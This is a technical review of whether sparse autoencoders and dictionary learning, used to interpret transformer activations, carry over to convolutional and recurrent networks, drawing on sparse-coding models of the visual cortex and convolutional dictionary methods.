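# Does Dictionary Learning for Interpretability Carry Over from Language Models to Convolutional and Recurrent Networks?

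## Dictionary learning and what carrying over would require

Dictionary learning methods describe data as sums of a few members from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained neural networks, apply these methods to a network's internal activity. They hope each member will match something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or a curve in a picture. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the activity of a larger one from a few active parts.

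Most work on SAEs concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Other networks process images on a grid, carry a memory from one step to the next, or do both. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transfer to such networks among the field's open problems.

### Activations in three architectures

An activation is the set of numbers a network computes at one layer for a given input. A transformer language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each token at each layer. A text of $T$ tokens thus has a $d \times T$ table of numbers at each layer. Each token's vector is a running total, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention components move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector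 separately, with the same weights for every token.

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, holds an array of height by width by channels, so each grid square has its own vector with one number per channel. The network computes a channel's value at a square from a small window of squares in the layer below, using the same weights at every position. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies an image classifier called InceptionV1, in which some layers use windows of five by five squares. In those layers, a connection between two channels consists of 25 weights, one for each relative position. In the connection between an early curve detector and a later one, the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the layout of activity across squares carries information that no single square holds.

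Recurrent networks read their input one step at a time and keep a hidden state, which they update by the same rule at each step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input and $h_t$ is the updated memory. A transformer can use attention to read the vectors of earlier tokens, but a recurrent network must store anything it keeps from the past in $h_t$. Some networks are both convolutional and recurrent. Their hidden state is a grid with channels, and they update the whole grid at every step.

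An SAE takes in one vector at a time. It is possible to slice these arrays into vectors by token, grid square or time step, and train an SAE on the slices. It is much less obvious whether the slices mean the same kind of thing in each case.

### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Interpretability is hard because only some of the numbers in an activation stand for one recognisable thing. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation, but another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Language models also have polysemantic units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

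One explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in a network small enough to draw. Their network squeezes a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into a smaller number $m$ of hidden values and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

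The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The network had two hidden dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

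When one feature is active, features that share part of its direction also look slightly active, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Rare features are seldom active together, so interference between them does little harm, and the ReLU filters out some of what remains. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reruns the toy model with all features equally important and describes a middle regime in which the network represents more than $m$ features, so their directions have to overlap, but may still leave some features out. Large networks have room for far more features than two dimensions allow, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

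Polysemantic units do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings even without superposition.

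The need for a dictionary also varies with the layer. In a convolutional layer or inside an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single units. The residual stream has no such operation, so its features may point in any direction. The units of a convolutional network are therefore somewhat more likely to be readable, and a dictionary has to improve on them.

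Superposition assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network stores each feature as a direction in activation space. If two features are present with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activation is $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their directions. Only the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear, so a feature such as "contains a dog's head" may be a very complicated function of the pixels and still contribute one fixed direction.

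Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions best describe every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version in language models and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls it a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

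*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls a feature linearly *represented* if it adds its own direction to the activation, and linearly *accessible* if a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can recover it. The paper proves that a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if the features must meet both conditions, and that linear and nonlinear readers differ in what they can recover.

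Theory gives some reason to expect linear structure outside transformers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives this structure from how a model learns the probabilities of outputs given contexts, and argues that it does not come from the choice of architecture. This is encouraging for recurrent language models, but it gives less reason to expect linear structure in a network that learned to label images or play a game, since the derivation starts from next-token prediction.

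### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to find the directions from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into a code $z$ of $n$ numbers, with $n$ usually several times larger than $d$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, the candidate feature directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $D$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

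$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, sums the absolute values of the coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The number of nonzero coefficients is a more direct measure of sparsity, but it stays constant under small changes and so provides no gradient for training. Researchers also fix each atom's length at one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink all its coefficients and lengthen its atoms to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

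Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e(x - b_d))$$

TopK fixes the number of active atoms directly, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. It also avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking every active coefficient below its proper value.

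A dictionary of three atoms in two dimensions illustrates most of this. The atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$ point 120 degrees apart. The offsets are zero and the atoms also serve as the encoder weights, so the encoder takes the inner product of $x$ with each atom.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, so that $x = (2, 0)$. The three inner products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the negative ones and leaves the code $(2, 0, 0)$, which is right and rebuilds $x$ exactly. Three features fit into two dimensions as long as they appear one at a time. (An L1 penalty would spoil this a little: with $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is smallest when the coefficient is 1.8.)

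Now suppose feature 2 is also active, with strength 1. The activation is $x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5, 0.87)$, and the inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder returns $(1.5, 0, 0)$, which misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1, although the code $(2, 1, 0)$ would rebuild $x$ perfectly. TopK with $k = 2$ does no better, because the second-largest inner product is zero.

Different encoder weights can fix the error for this pair of features, but no one set of weights works for every pair. To read feature 1 correctly when feature 2 is also active, the encoder has to compute $x_1 + 0.58x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two coordinates of $x$. When feature 3 is active instead, it has to compute $x_1 - 0.58x_2$, and a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot compute both. A slower procedure that repeatedly adjusts a code to reduce the error would find $(2, 1, 0)$.

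### From images to language models

Sparse coding began in vision science as an account of cells in the visual cortex, and early SAEs worked directly on images. According to the primer in *Position* (2025), they found features such as edges in pictures of handwritten digits. In the autumn of 2023, two papers brought SAEs to wide attention as a tool for language models.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a feature's readability automatically, a language model described the feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. SAE features scored higher than single coordinates, random directions and the features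 found by two older decomposition methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the final layer.

Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into dictionaries of various sizes, focusing on one with 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron in the network responds to Arabic script this selectively.

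Researchers quickly scaled up SAEs, and in 2024 Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million atoms on GPT-4. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies that use SAEs to examine how models represent languages and grammar, to classify and retrieve text, and to steer what a model writes. Ready-made SAEs exist for open models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Related methods use sparse dictionaries to trace how features in one layer drive features in later ones. Researchers still dispute how much any of this reveals about the network's own workings.

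### Reconstruction, readability and faithfulness

"SAEs work on convolutional networks" could mean three different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Carrying over could mean that the training procedure works, meaning that the SAE rebuilds activations accurately from few atoms. This is the least demanding claim, since the procedure needs only a supply of vectors. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size, with an atom for every possible activation, would rebuild everything perfectly with one active atom at a time but reveal no structure. Even a good reconstruction can lose information that affects the network's output. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstructions, its language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

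A stronger claim is that the features are readable, so that a short description predicts when each one is active. Bricken and colleagues ran a control which shows that readable features can reflect patterns in the data rather than anything the network has learned. They trained an SAE on a transformer with randomised weights and scored its features with their automated method. The median score was higher than for the trained network. Many of the random network's features fired on one particular token, which made them trivial to describe. Human raters preferred the trained network's features, which also did better in a test on outputs. In that test, a language model used a feature's description to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74 per cent for the trained network and 50 per cent, or chance, for the random one.

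The most demanding claim is that features are faithful: the network itself uses them, and changing them changes its behaviour as their labels predict. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic-script feature from the activations, the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters. Cunningham and colleagues tested a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something in a short story. They ran the model on a second version of the story with a different recipient, recorded its code $\bar{z}$, and moved selected features of the original run to those values:

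$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{z}_j - z_j)\, d_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of features chosen for editing. SAE features required fewer and smaller edits than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the second story.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish usefulness from faithfulness. A feature can work well for steering a model, or as an input to a classifier, even if it plays no part in how the unedited model reaches its answers.

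### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting faithful features in convolutional and recurrent networks, and not just low reconstruction error, rests on four premises:

1. Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.
2. Researchers can pool the vectors from all positions and time steps as samples that one dictionary explains.
3. One feedforward encoding step finds the right code.
4. The tests that SAEs have passed on transformers show that the method finds what a network uses.

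Premises 1 to 3 are about recovering the right pieces. Premise 4 is about whether the pieces matter to the network.

Premise 1 fails if a feature occupies a curve or surface in activation space instead of a line, if two features together produce something other than the sum of their directions, or if many features are active at once. It also fails if a feature's direction does not stay fixed. For example, a recurrent network might hold the same remembered item along one direction at one step and along another at the next. Reconstruction error may not reveal this, because a large dictionary can cover a moving direction with a separate atom for each position.

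Premise 2 is a methodological habit that researchers seldom defend. Bricken and colleagues built their training set by running 40 million stretches of text through the transformer, taking the vectors of 250 tokens from each, and shuffling them together. The SAE was then trained on about eight billion vectors, with no record of which came from neighboring tokens. Doing the same to a convolutional layer with a 14 by 14 grid and 512 channels turns each image into 196 vectors of length 512 that are treated as unrelated.

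Neighbouring squares cover overlapping parts of the image, and one object can leave traces on many of them. If the network represents an arrangement across squares, like the curve in InceptionV1's weights, shuffling removes that arrangement from the SAE's training data. The network applies the same weights at every square, which gives some reason to expect a given channel pattern to mean the same thing everywhere, but pooling also fails if squares at the border, or early and late time steps, use different directions for the same feature. Successive hidden states are also difficult to use because each may consist largely of what the previous one already held.

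Bricken and colleagues give an argument for premise 3. Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, and the network does not solve that problem in its own layers. A powerful iterative method might therefore recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as a transformer's MLP layer, one weighted sum and one nonlinearity, so it should be able to separate features about as well as that layer can.

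The three-atom example shows how the premise can fail. When overlapping atoms are active together, a one-step encoder can miss a feature that is present. How often this happens depends on how much the atoms overlap and how many are active at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a shared one-step encoder can do worse than a separate search for each input. The argument from matching power is also about transformers, and one step may be too weak for a recurrent network that processes the same input over several steps, since features can compete and early errors can be corrected during those steps.

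Premise 4 can fail even for transformers. An edit may change behaviour through a route that the unedited network never uses, so that the test succeeds even though the explanation is wrong. The premise can also hold for transformers but not for other networks. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, each feature acts almost linearly on the output. They acknowledge that this makes linear features more likely there and their results less likely to generalise, but they are reassured by Cunningham and colleagues' results on multilayer transformers. The causal evidence in those results comes mainly from one task and one family of small transformers.

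The tests may not carry over either. Subtracting a feature at one position in a convolutional layer may leave it present at neighbouring positions, so a feature the network relies on would appear unused. In a recurrent network, the next update may overwrite an edit, or the edit may persist through every later step, so the size of its effect depends on when it is made as well as on the feature.

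## Sparse coding as a model of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists hoped to use sparse coding to explain cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of these cells, known as simple cells, respond best to an edge or bar with a particular orientation, scale and position in the visual field. A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light that drives it. For simple cells, this pattern usually resembles a Gabor function, a wave that fades with distance from its centre, leaving a few parallel light and dark stripes.

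The proposed explanation was that natural scenes are easiest to build from these shapes. In the thirty years since, researchers have argued about how much they can conclude from a readable dictionary.

### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from a conjecture about images: a few members of a large set are enough to describe any one of them. They treated a small patch $I$ as a sum of atoms $\phi_i$ with coefficients $a_i$, and looked for atoms that minimise

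$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma)$$

This is the SAE's loss with a more general penalty. The function $S$ penalizes spreading activity over many coefficients, and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of $S$, including the absolute value used in the L1 penalty, and got similar results. They searched numerically for the best coefficients for each patch, rather than computing them with a trained encoder, and then adjusted the atoms. Neurons could do this search by inhibiting one another.

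The patches measured 16 by 16 pixels and came from ten nature photographs taken in the American northwest. A filter first evened out the strength of coarse and fine detail (whitening) and removed the finest detail. The 192 atoms began as random patterns and settled after training on about 400,000 patches.

Almost all of the atoms became short, edge-like patterns, each confined to part of the patch, with its own orientation and selective for one scale. On average, an atom covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling) and had a length-to-width ratio of 1.3. The figures for simple cells are about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2, so the resemblance was good but not exact.

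Olshausen and Field also ran the procedure on artificial images made from known sparse parts, including overlapping Gabor patterns, and it recovered the parts. PCA, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, did much worse on natural scenes. Its components stretched across the whole patch, and few resembled the receptive field of any known cell. PCA also gives the same components for noise that has the frequency content of natural scenes but none of their edges, because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels.

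An atom is not quite the same thing as a receptive field. The atom is what a unit adds to the reconstruction, while the receptive field is the input that drives the unit. Olshausen and Field therefore probed their units with single spots of light, as a physiologist might, and obtained shapes very similar to the atoms. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, later derived an approximation for the receptive fields that such probing finds. If the columns of $D$ are the atoms, the receptive fields are roughly the rows of

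$$(D^\top D + \mu \mathbf{1})^{-1} D^\top$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive constant and $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $D^\top D$ holds the overlaps between atoms, so the more they overlap, the more the two sets of shapes can differ. An SAE has the same two sets, in its decoder and its encoder.

### Why more atoms than dimensions

The 1996 dictionary had 192 atoms, fewer than the 256 pixels in each patch. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, estimate that this kind of filtering leaves only about 100 independent dimensions in a patch of that size. By that estimate, the dictionary was already overcomplete, with about twice as many atoms as dimensions.

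They give several reasons for wanting a larger set of atoms. It can match more of the structures in images and so describe each image with fewer atoms. The code can also change smoothly when something in the image moves, and it tolerates imprecise coefficients. Another reason is anatomical, since V1 has far more cells for each viewing direction than the optic nerve has signals, as van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998) point out in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*.

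In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) argued that sparse coding also makes a unit's response differ from a plain weighted sum of its input. Overlapping atoms can be combined in many ways to build the same image, and the sparsity penalty selects only the atoms that the image needs. Real simple cells depart weakly from weighted sums, and Olshausen and Field suggested this selection as a possible reason. This prediction is more telling than the shape of the atoms because it concerns how cells behave when several of them could account for the same stimulus.

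Adding atoms also changes the kinds of atom that appear. Olshausen and colleagues trained dictionaries that were 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, with 10, 5 or 1 per cent of the coefficients active at each size. With 100 atoms, one for each dimension, they had found only Gabor-like edges. As they raised either the size or the sparsity, this single family split into long ridges, round blobs and gratings. The blobs probably represent corners and line endings. A blob may overlap strongly with a long edge and still stay inactive, because a ridge describes the edge better. SAE researchers also choose size and sparsity, and this experiment suggests that a feature found at one setting may have no counterpart at another.

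### Moving images and tolerance to small shifts

Simple cells often respond only to movement in one direction, which still photographs cannot show. In *Independent component analysis of natural image sequences*, van Hateren and Ruderman (1998) therefore applied independent component analysis (ICA) to video of natural scenes. ICA finds components whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible. It is closely related to sparse coding, and the two are equivalent when there are no more atoms than pixels and the reconstruction is exact. On video, the components resembled moving edges or bars, and the filters that detect them resembled waves drifting behind a stationary window. ICA on still images had produced filters only at the finest scale the pixels allow. Video also produced coarser filters, which van Hateren and van der Schaaf associate with faster movement.

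*Learning Sparse, Overcomplete Representations of Time-Varying Natural Images* (Olshausen, 2003) learned an overcomplete dictionary from natural movies. Olshausen's lecture slides *Things we think we know, and things we should know* show one such dictionary of 200 atoms, each a clip of 12 by 12 pixels and seven frames that can start at any time. The patterns in the 2003 atoms move, so the atoms do not factor into a fixed image and a separate time course. A pursuit algorithm over space and time converted continuous video into scattered, brief, spike-like events.

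Complex cells, another type found in V1, need a bigger change to the model. A complex cell keeps responding to an edge of its preferred orientation as the edge shifts slightly. In ordinary sparse coding, such a shift passes activity from one atom to another. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland therefore joined atoms into pairs, written $\phi_i^R$ and $\phi_i^I$, that share an amplitude $\sigma_i$ and a phase $\alpha_i$:

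$$I(x,t) \approx \sum_i \sigma_i(t)\,\big[\cos\alpha_i(t)\,\phi_i^R(x) + \sin\alpha_i(t)\,\phi_i^I(x)\big]$$

The loss penalised large or rapidly changing amplitudes but did not constrain the phases. After training on nature documentaries, the two atoms in each pair showed the same pattern shifted by a quarter of a cycle, although the loss did not require this. Changing the phase moves the pattern's position. When an edge drifts past, the amplitude stays high while the phase advances steadily, so the amplitude indicates that the edge is present and the phase indicates its position.

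Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009) reported a similar split in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*. Their model of video uses separate variables for the identity of a visual element and for its attributes. After training, the identity variables behaved like complex cells and the attribute variables like simple cells.

A shift-tolerant edge is an exception to premise 1 because it moves around a circle in the plane of its two atoms as its phase changes. A standard SAE would represent it with several features, while Olshausen and colleagues' model uses one.

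### From V1-like atoms to a theory of V1

The resemblance between learned atoms and V1 cells is weak evidence that V1 performs sparse coding, because there are many other possible explanations. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The 'Independent Components' of natural scenes are edge filters*, obtained Gabor-like filters by maximising the information that a network passes on. This method amounts to ICA, however, so it might count as sparse coding under another name.

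Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, give a more general reason for doubt. They consider a neuron with input $x$ and connection weights $w$ that learns by the rule

$$\Delta w \propto x\, f(w^\top x)$$

Brito and Gerstner show that sparse coding with one unit, several kinds of ICA and standard models of how synapses change all reduce to this rule, with different functions $f$. On average the rule increases $\langle F(w^\top x)\rangle$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$ and the brackets mean an average over inputs. They tried ten choices of $f$ on patches of natural images. Seven, including a cubic and a sine function, produced localised, oriented filters. Reversing the sign of any of these seven produced random-looking patterns. Only linear and symmetric functions gave no oriented filters with either sign.

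The exact learning rule makes little difference because of how filters respond to photographs. The output of a small oriented filter is near zero over most of an image and occasionally very large, and other filters show this pattern less strongly. Most learning rules push filters either towards such outputs or away from them. Brito and Gerstner conclude that localised receptive fields require neither an overcomplete code nor sparse activity across the network.

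Sparse coding can learn atoms like simple cells even without photographs. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* describes earlier work in which Albert and colleagues obtained such atoms by applying sparse coding to still images of these waves. The paper itself gets complex-cell behaviour from the same waves with a different objective, which favours outputs that change slowly.

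The filters' general shape isn't enough to decide between theories, but their details might be. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf ran ICA on patches from more than 4,000 photographs and compared the filters with published measurements of macaque simple cells. The distributions of frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length and aspect ratio all matched within error. The distributions of preferred spatial frequency did not match, since the cells covered a wide range of scales while the filters were clustered near the finest.

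Ringach compared the overall shapes of receptive fields in macaque V1 with those of learned filters. He recorded from cells while showing sequences of gratings, discarded measurements that eye movements might have spoiled, and fitted a Gabor function to each of the 70 remaining cells. He then measured the width and length of each Gabor's window in wave cycles, by multiplying each dimension by the wave's frequency. Both values are low for blob-like fields and rise for fields with many stripes. He compared the cells with ICA filters from van Hateren and colleagues and sparse coding filters from Olshausen. The filters mostly had more stripes than the real cells, and neither method produced many of the blob-like receptive fields that are common in monkey V1. Van Hateren's approach had therefore matched V1 well on several individual properties but not on the overall distribution of shapes.

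Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories on this evidence, because their predictions depend on the choice of images, the preprocessing and the algorithm. Later work partly supported him. Olshausen and colleagues found blobs in their larger dictionaries and cite a result by Rehn and Sommer, who limited the number of active units, as a TopK SAE does, instead of their total activity, and obtained a variety of shapes closer to that in the cortex. But if dictionary size, the form of the penalty and the preprocessing can all change the shapes, finding a setting that matches V1 is weak evidence that V1 uses it.

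*Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* reports another mismatch with real neurons. Sparse coding and ICA trained on movies tend to produce units whose sensitivity rises and falls symmetrically over time, while the time course in real neurons is asymmetric. The paper proposes prediction of future input as an alternative principle.

The theory also requires oriented filters to offer some benefit. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, note that published estimates of how much more redundancy ICA removes than PCA ranged from almost nothing to more than 100 per cent. Recordings of sparse firing support the theory more directly, and Olshausen's slides list examples from insects, songbirds, rats and monkeys. These recordings make a sparse code in V1 plausible, but a cell can fire rarely for reasons unrelated to minimising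 $E$.

So the statistics of the data can produce plausible atoms even when the system they are supposed to explain contributes nothing. Olshausen and Field wrote in 1996 that their result "should not come as a surprise", given how much localised, oriented structure natural images contain. The random-weight control by Bricken and colleagues supports the same point for text. The way data are sampled can also affect the atoms. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf found too many horizontal and vertical filters. They rotated every patch to a random angle, which removes any preferred direction from the scenes, but some of the excess remained because of the square grid of pixels.

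### What changes when the data are activations

The cortex does not share weights across the visual field. Each part of V1 has its own cells and connections, so it makes sense for a model of V1 to have separate atoms for the same edge in different places, and patch dictionaries do contain many such shifted copies. A convolutional network does share weights, so the same redundancy in a dictionary for its activations would come from the method of analysis rather than the network's structure.

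The dictionaries also differ in what they describe. Olshausen and Field decomposed images, then compared the atoms with cells that played no part in training. An SAE decomposes the activity of the network it is meant to explain, so that independent comparison is lost. In return, a researcher can change one feature and rerun the network on the same input, which is very hard to do in a brain.

*Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer, 2005) applied ICA to the outputs of simulated complex cells to predict what cells beyond V1 might do with such signals. The components combined cells that responded to the same edge at different scales. The method is close to what an SAE does with a network layer.

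### Comparing SAE features with brain recordings

Recent studies again use the brain as an outside reference. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE units with functional MRI (fMRI) recordings from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 natural scenes. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Mao and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of six vision networks (five transformers and the convolutional ResNet50). Each SAE had 16 times as many atoms as its layer had dimensions. For most networks, the SAE received one summary vector per image, which leaves out the spatial layout. For each voxel, they then looked for the SAE unit whose responses to the same images were most similar to the voxel's.

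The highest similarity between any voxel and its best match was 0.76, but the average across voxels was only about 0.24. The measure works like a correlation, so 0.24 corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variance. The average is still well above chance, because the best of a million unrelated units would reach only about 0.05 over 9,000 images. Noise in fMRI also limits how good any match can be. ResNet50 averaged 0.231 and a transformer trained by the same method averaged 0.233, so the convolutional design made almost no difference.

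It is less clear that the SAEs contributed anything. Mao and colleagues compared voxels with the SAE units' values before the ReLU, which are weighted sums of the network's activations and are not sparse. Their main results include no comparison with the networks' own units or with networks that have random weights. The ranking of networks also depends on the measure. The transformer with the highest average similarity ranked last on how well its matched atoms reproduced relationships between voxels in a separately trained predictor of brain activity.

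*Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) compares an SAE with a method that describes images using a set of learned prototypes. The SAE, trained on features from the vision model DINOv3, predicted fMRI responses less well than the prototype method. For a brain area that responds to places, the five most heavily weighted SAE features mostly picked out outdoor scenes, which roughly matches what the area responds to. For areas that respond to faces and bodies, the prototypes gave more coherent sets of images than the SAE features did.

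*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) extends the approach to three multimodal models. It uses their SAE features to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions, averaged over four people, and selects 185, 184 and 190 "brain-aligned" features from the three models. The similar totals are weak evidence that the models have much in common, because the selection rule takes at most 50 features for each of seven brain networks and then removes duplicates.

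*BrainExplore* (2025) applies an SAE to brain recordings. About 10,000 measured responses were too few, so the researchers added about 120,000 that a separate model had predicted from images. The predictions were close to zero for noisy voxels, and a single SAE trained on the mixture gave sparser codes for predicted responses than for measured ones. Because most of the training data was predicted, some atoms may reflect the prediction model more than the brain.

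## Weight tying: one dictionary shared by every position

The shifted copies that fill a patch dictionary are unnecessary when the network under study has tied weights, meaning the same weights at every position. Signal-processing researchers avoid the copies by tying the dictionary too, and they have proved under what conditions a tied dictionary yields the right code. An SAE trained on the pooled squares of a convolutional layer is the simplest case of their theory.

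### Patch dictionaries and convolutional dictionaries

Take a one-dimensional signal $x$ of $N$ numbers, such as a sound recording. A patch dictionary $D_L$ is a set of $m$ atoms of length $n$, where $n$ is much smaller than $N$. If $P_i x$ is the window of $n$ numbers that starts at position $i$, a pursuit looks for a sparse code $\alpha_i$ such that

$$P_i x \approx D_L\,\alpha_i$$

It does this for each window separately. Overlapping windows give several estimates of the same number, which researchers usually average. Training is also local. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) says the simplest way to learn a convolutional layer without labels is to cut patches from random positions, learn features from them, and apply the resulting feature extractor across the whole input. Training an SAE on vectors from randomly chosen grid squares uses the same method.

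A convolutional dictionary consists of all the shifted copies of $m$ short atoms $d_1, \dots, d_m$. It has $mN$ members, one for each shape at each position, but only $mn$ numbers to learn. The code is a set of maps $z_1, \dots, z_m$, each as long as the signal, and

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j * z_j$$

The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of $d_j$ at every position, multiplies each copy by the value of $z_j$ there, and adds up the results. The pursuit searches for all the maps jointly, so an atom that starts outside a window can account for part of what is in it.

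If a signal contains one copy of the shape (1, 2, 1) and zeros elsewhere, a convolutional code describes it with one nonzero coefficient. The five windows of length three that touch the shape are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). To describe each window with one atom, a patch dictionary needs five atoms, and the separate codes have five nonzero coefficients in total.

A shape of length $n$ can overlap a window of length $n$ in $2n-1$ ways, so a dictionary for windows cut from signals made of $m$ shapes needs $(2n-1)m$ atoms. Ten shapes of length 8 need 150 atoms. In images the shifts run in two directions, so each 8 × 8 filter needs 15 × 15 = 225 atoms, and ten filters need 2,250. Each patch has only 64 pixels, so this dictionary is about 35 times overcomplete. The largest dictionary that Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland trained was 10 times overcomplete.

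Even a patch dictionary with every shifted copy of each atom would not always be enough to identify the atom in a patch. *Working Locally Thinking Globally* (Papyan, Sulam and Elad, 2017) points out that at the outermost shifts, only one of the atom's values falls inside the window. Every atom then looks the same in that window, and only the neighbouring windows show which one it is.

*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) describes the benefit of convolutional training as separating "what" from "where", with the filters holding the shapes and the maps holding their locations. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) recommends the convolutional form whenever the alignment of the shapes is not known in advance. That is usually the case inside a network, since nobody knows beforehand which squares a feature will occupy.

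### Experiments with both kinds of training

Convolutional training also changes which shapes appear. Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010) found in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* that patch training rarely produces anything but oriented edges. Their convolutional training also produced corners, crosses, gratings and spots with a contrasting surround. A likely reason is that each common edge takes up many atoms in a patch dictionary, leaving few for rarer shapes. This would also explain why blobs and gratings appeared when Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland enlarged their patch dictionaries.

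In *Deconvolutional Networks*, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) stacked dictionaries, each describing the maps produced by the one below. The second dictionary resembles an SAE applied to a convolutional layer, because its input is a grid with channels. They built one convolutional stack and one using a standard patch method, both from the same photographs of fruit and vegetables. The first layer of each stack consisted of edges. The second layer of the convolutional stack contained corners, T-junctions and curves, while that of the patch stack contained little more than larger edges.

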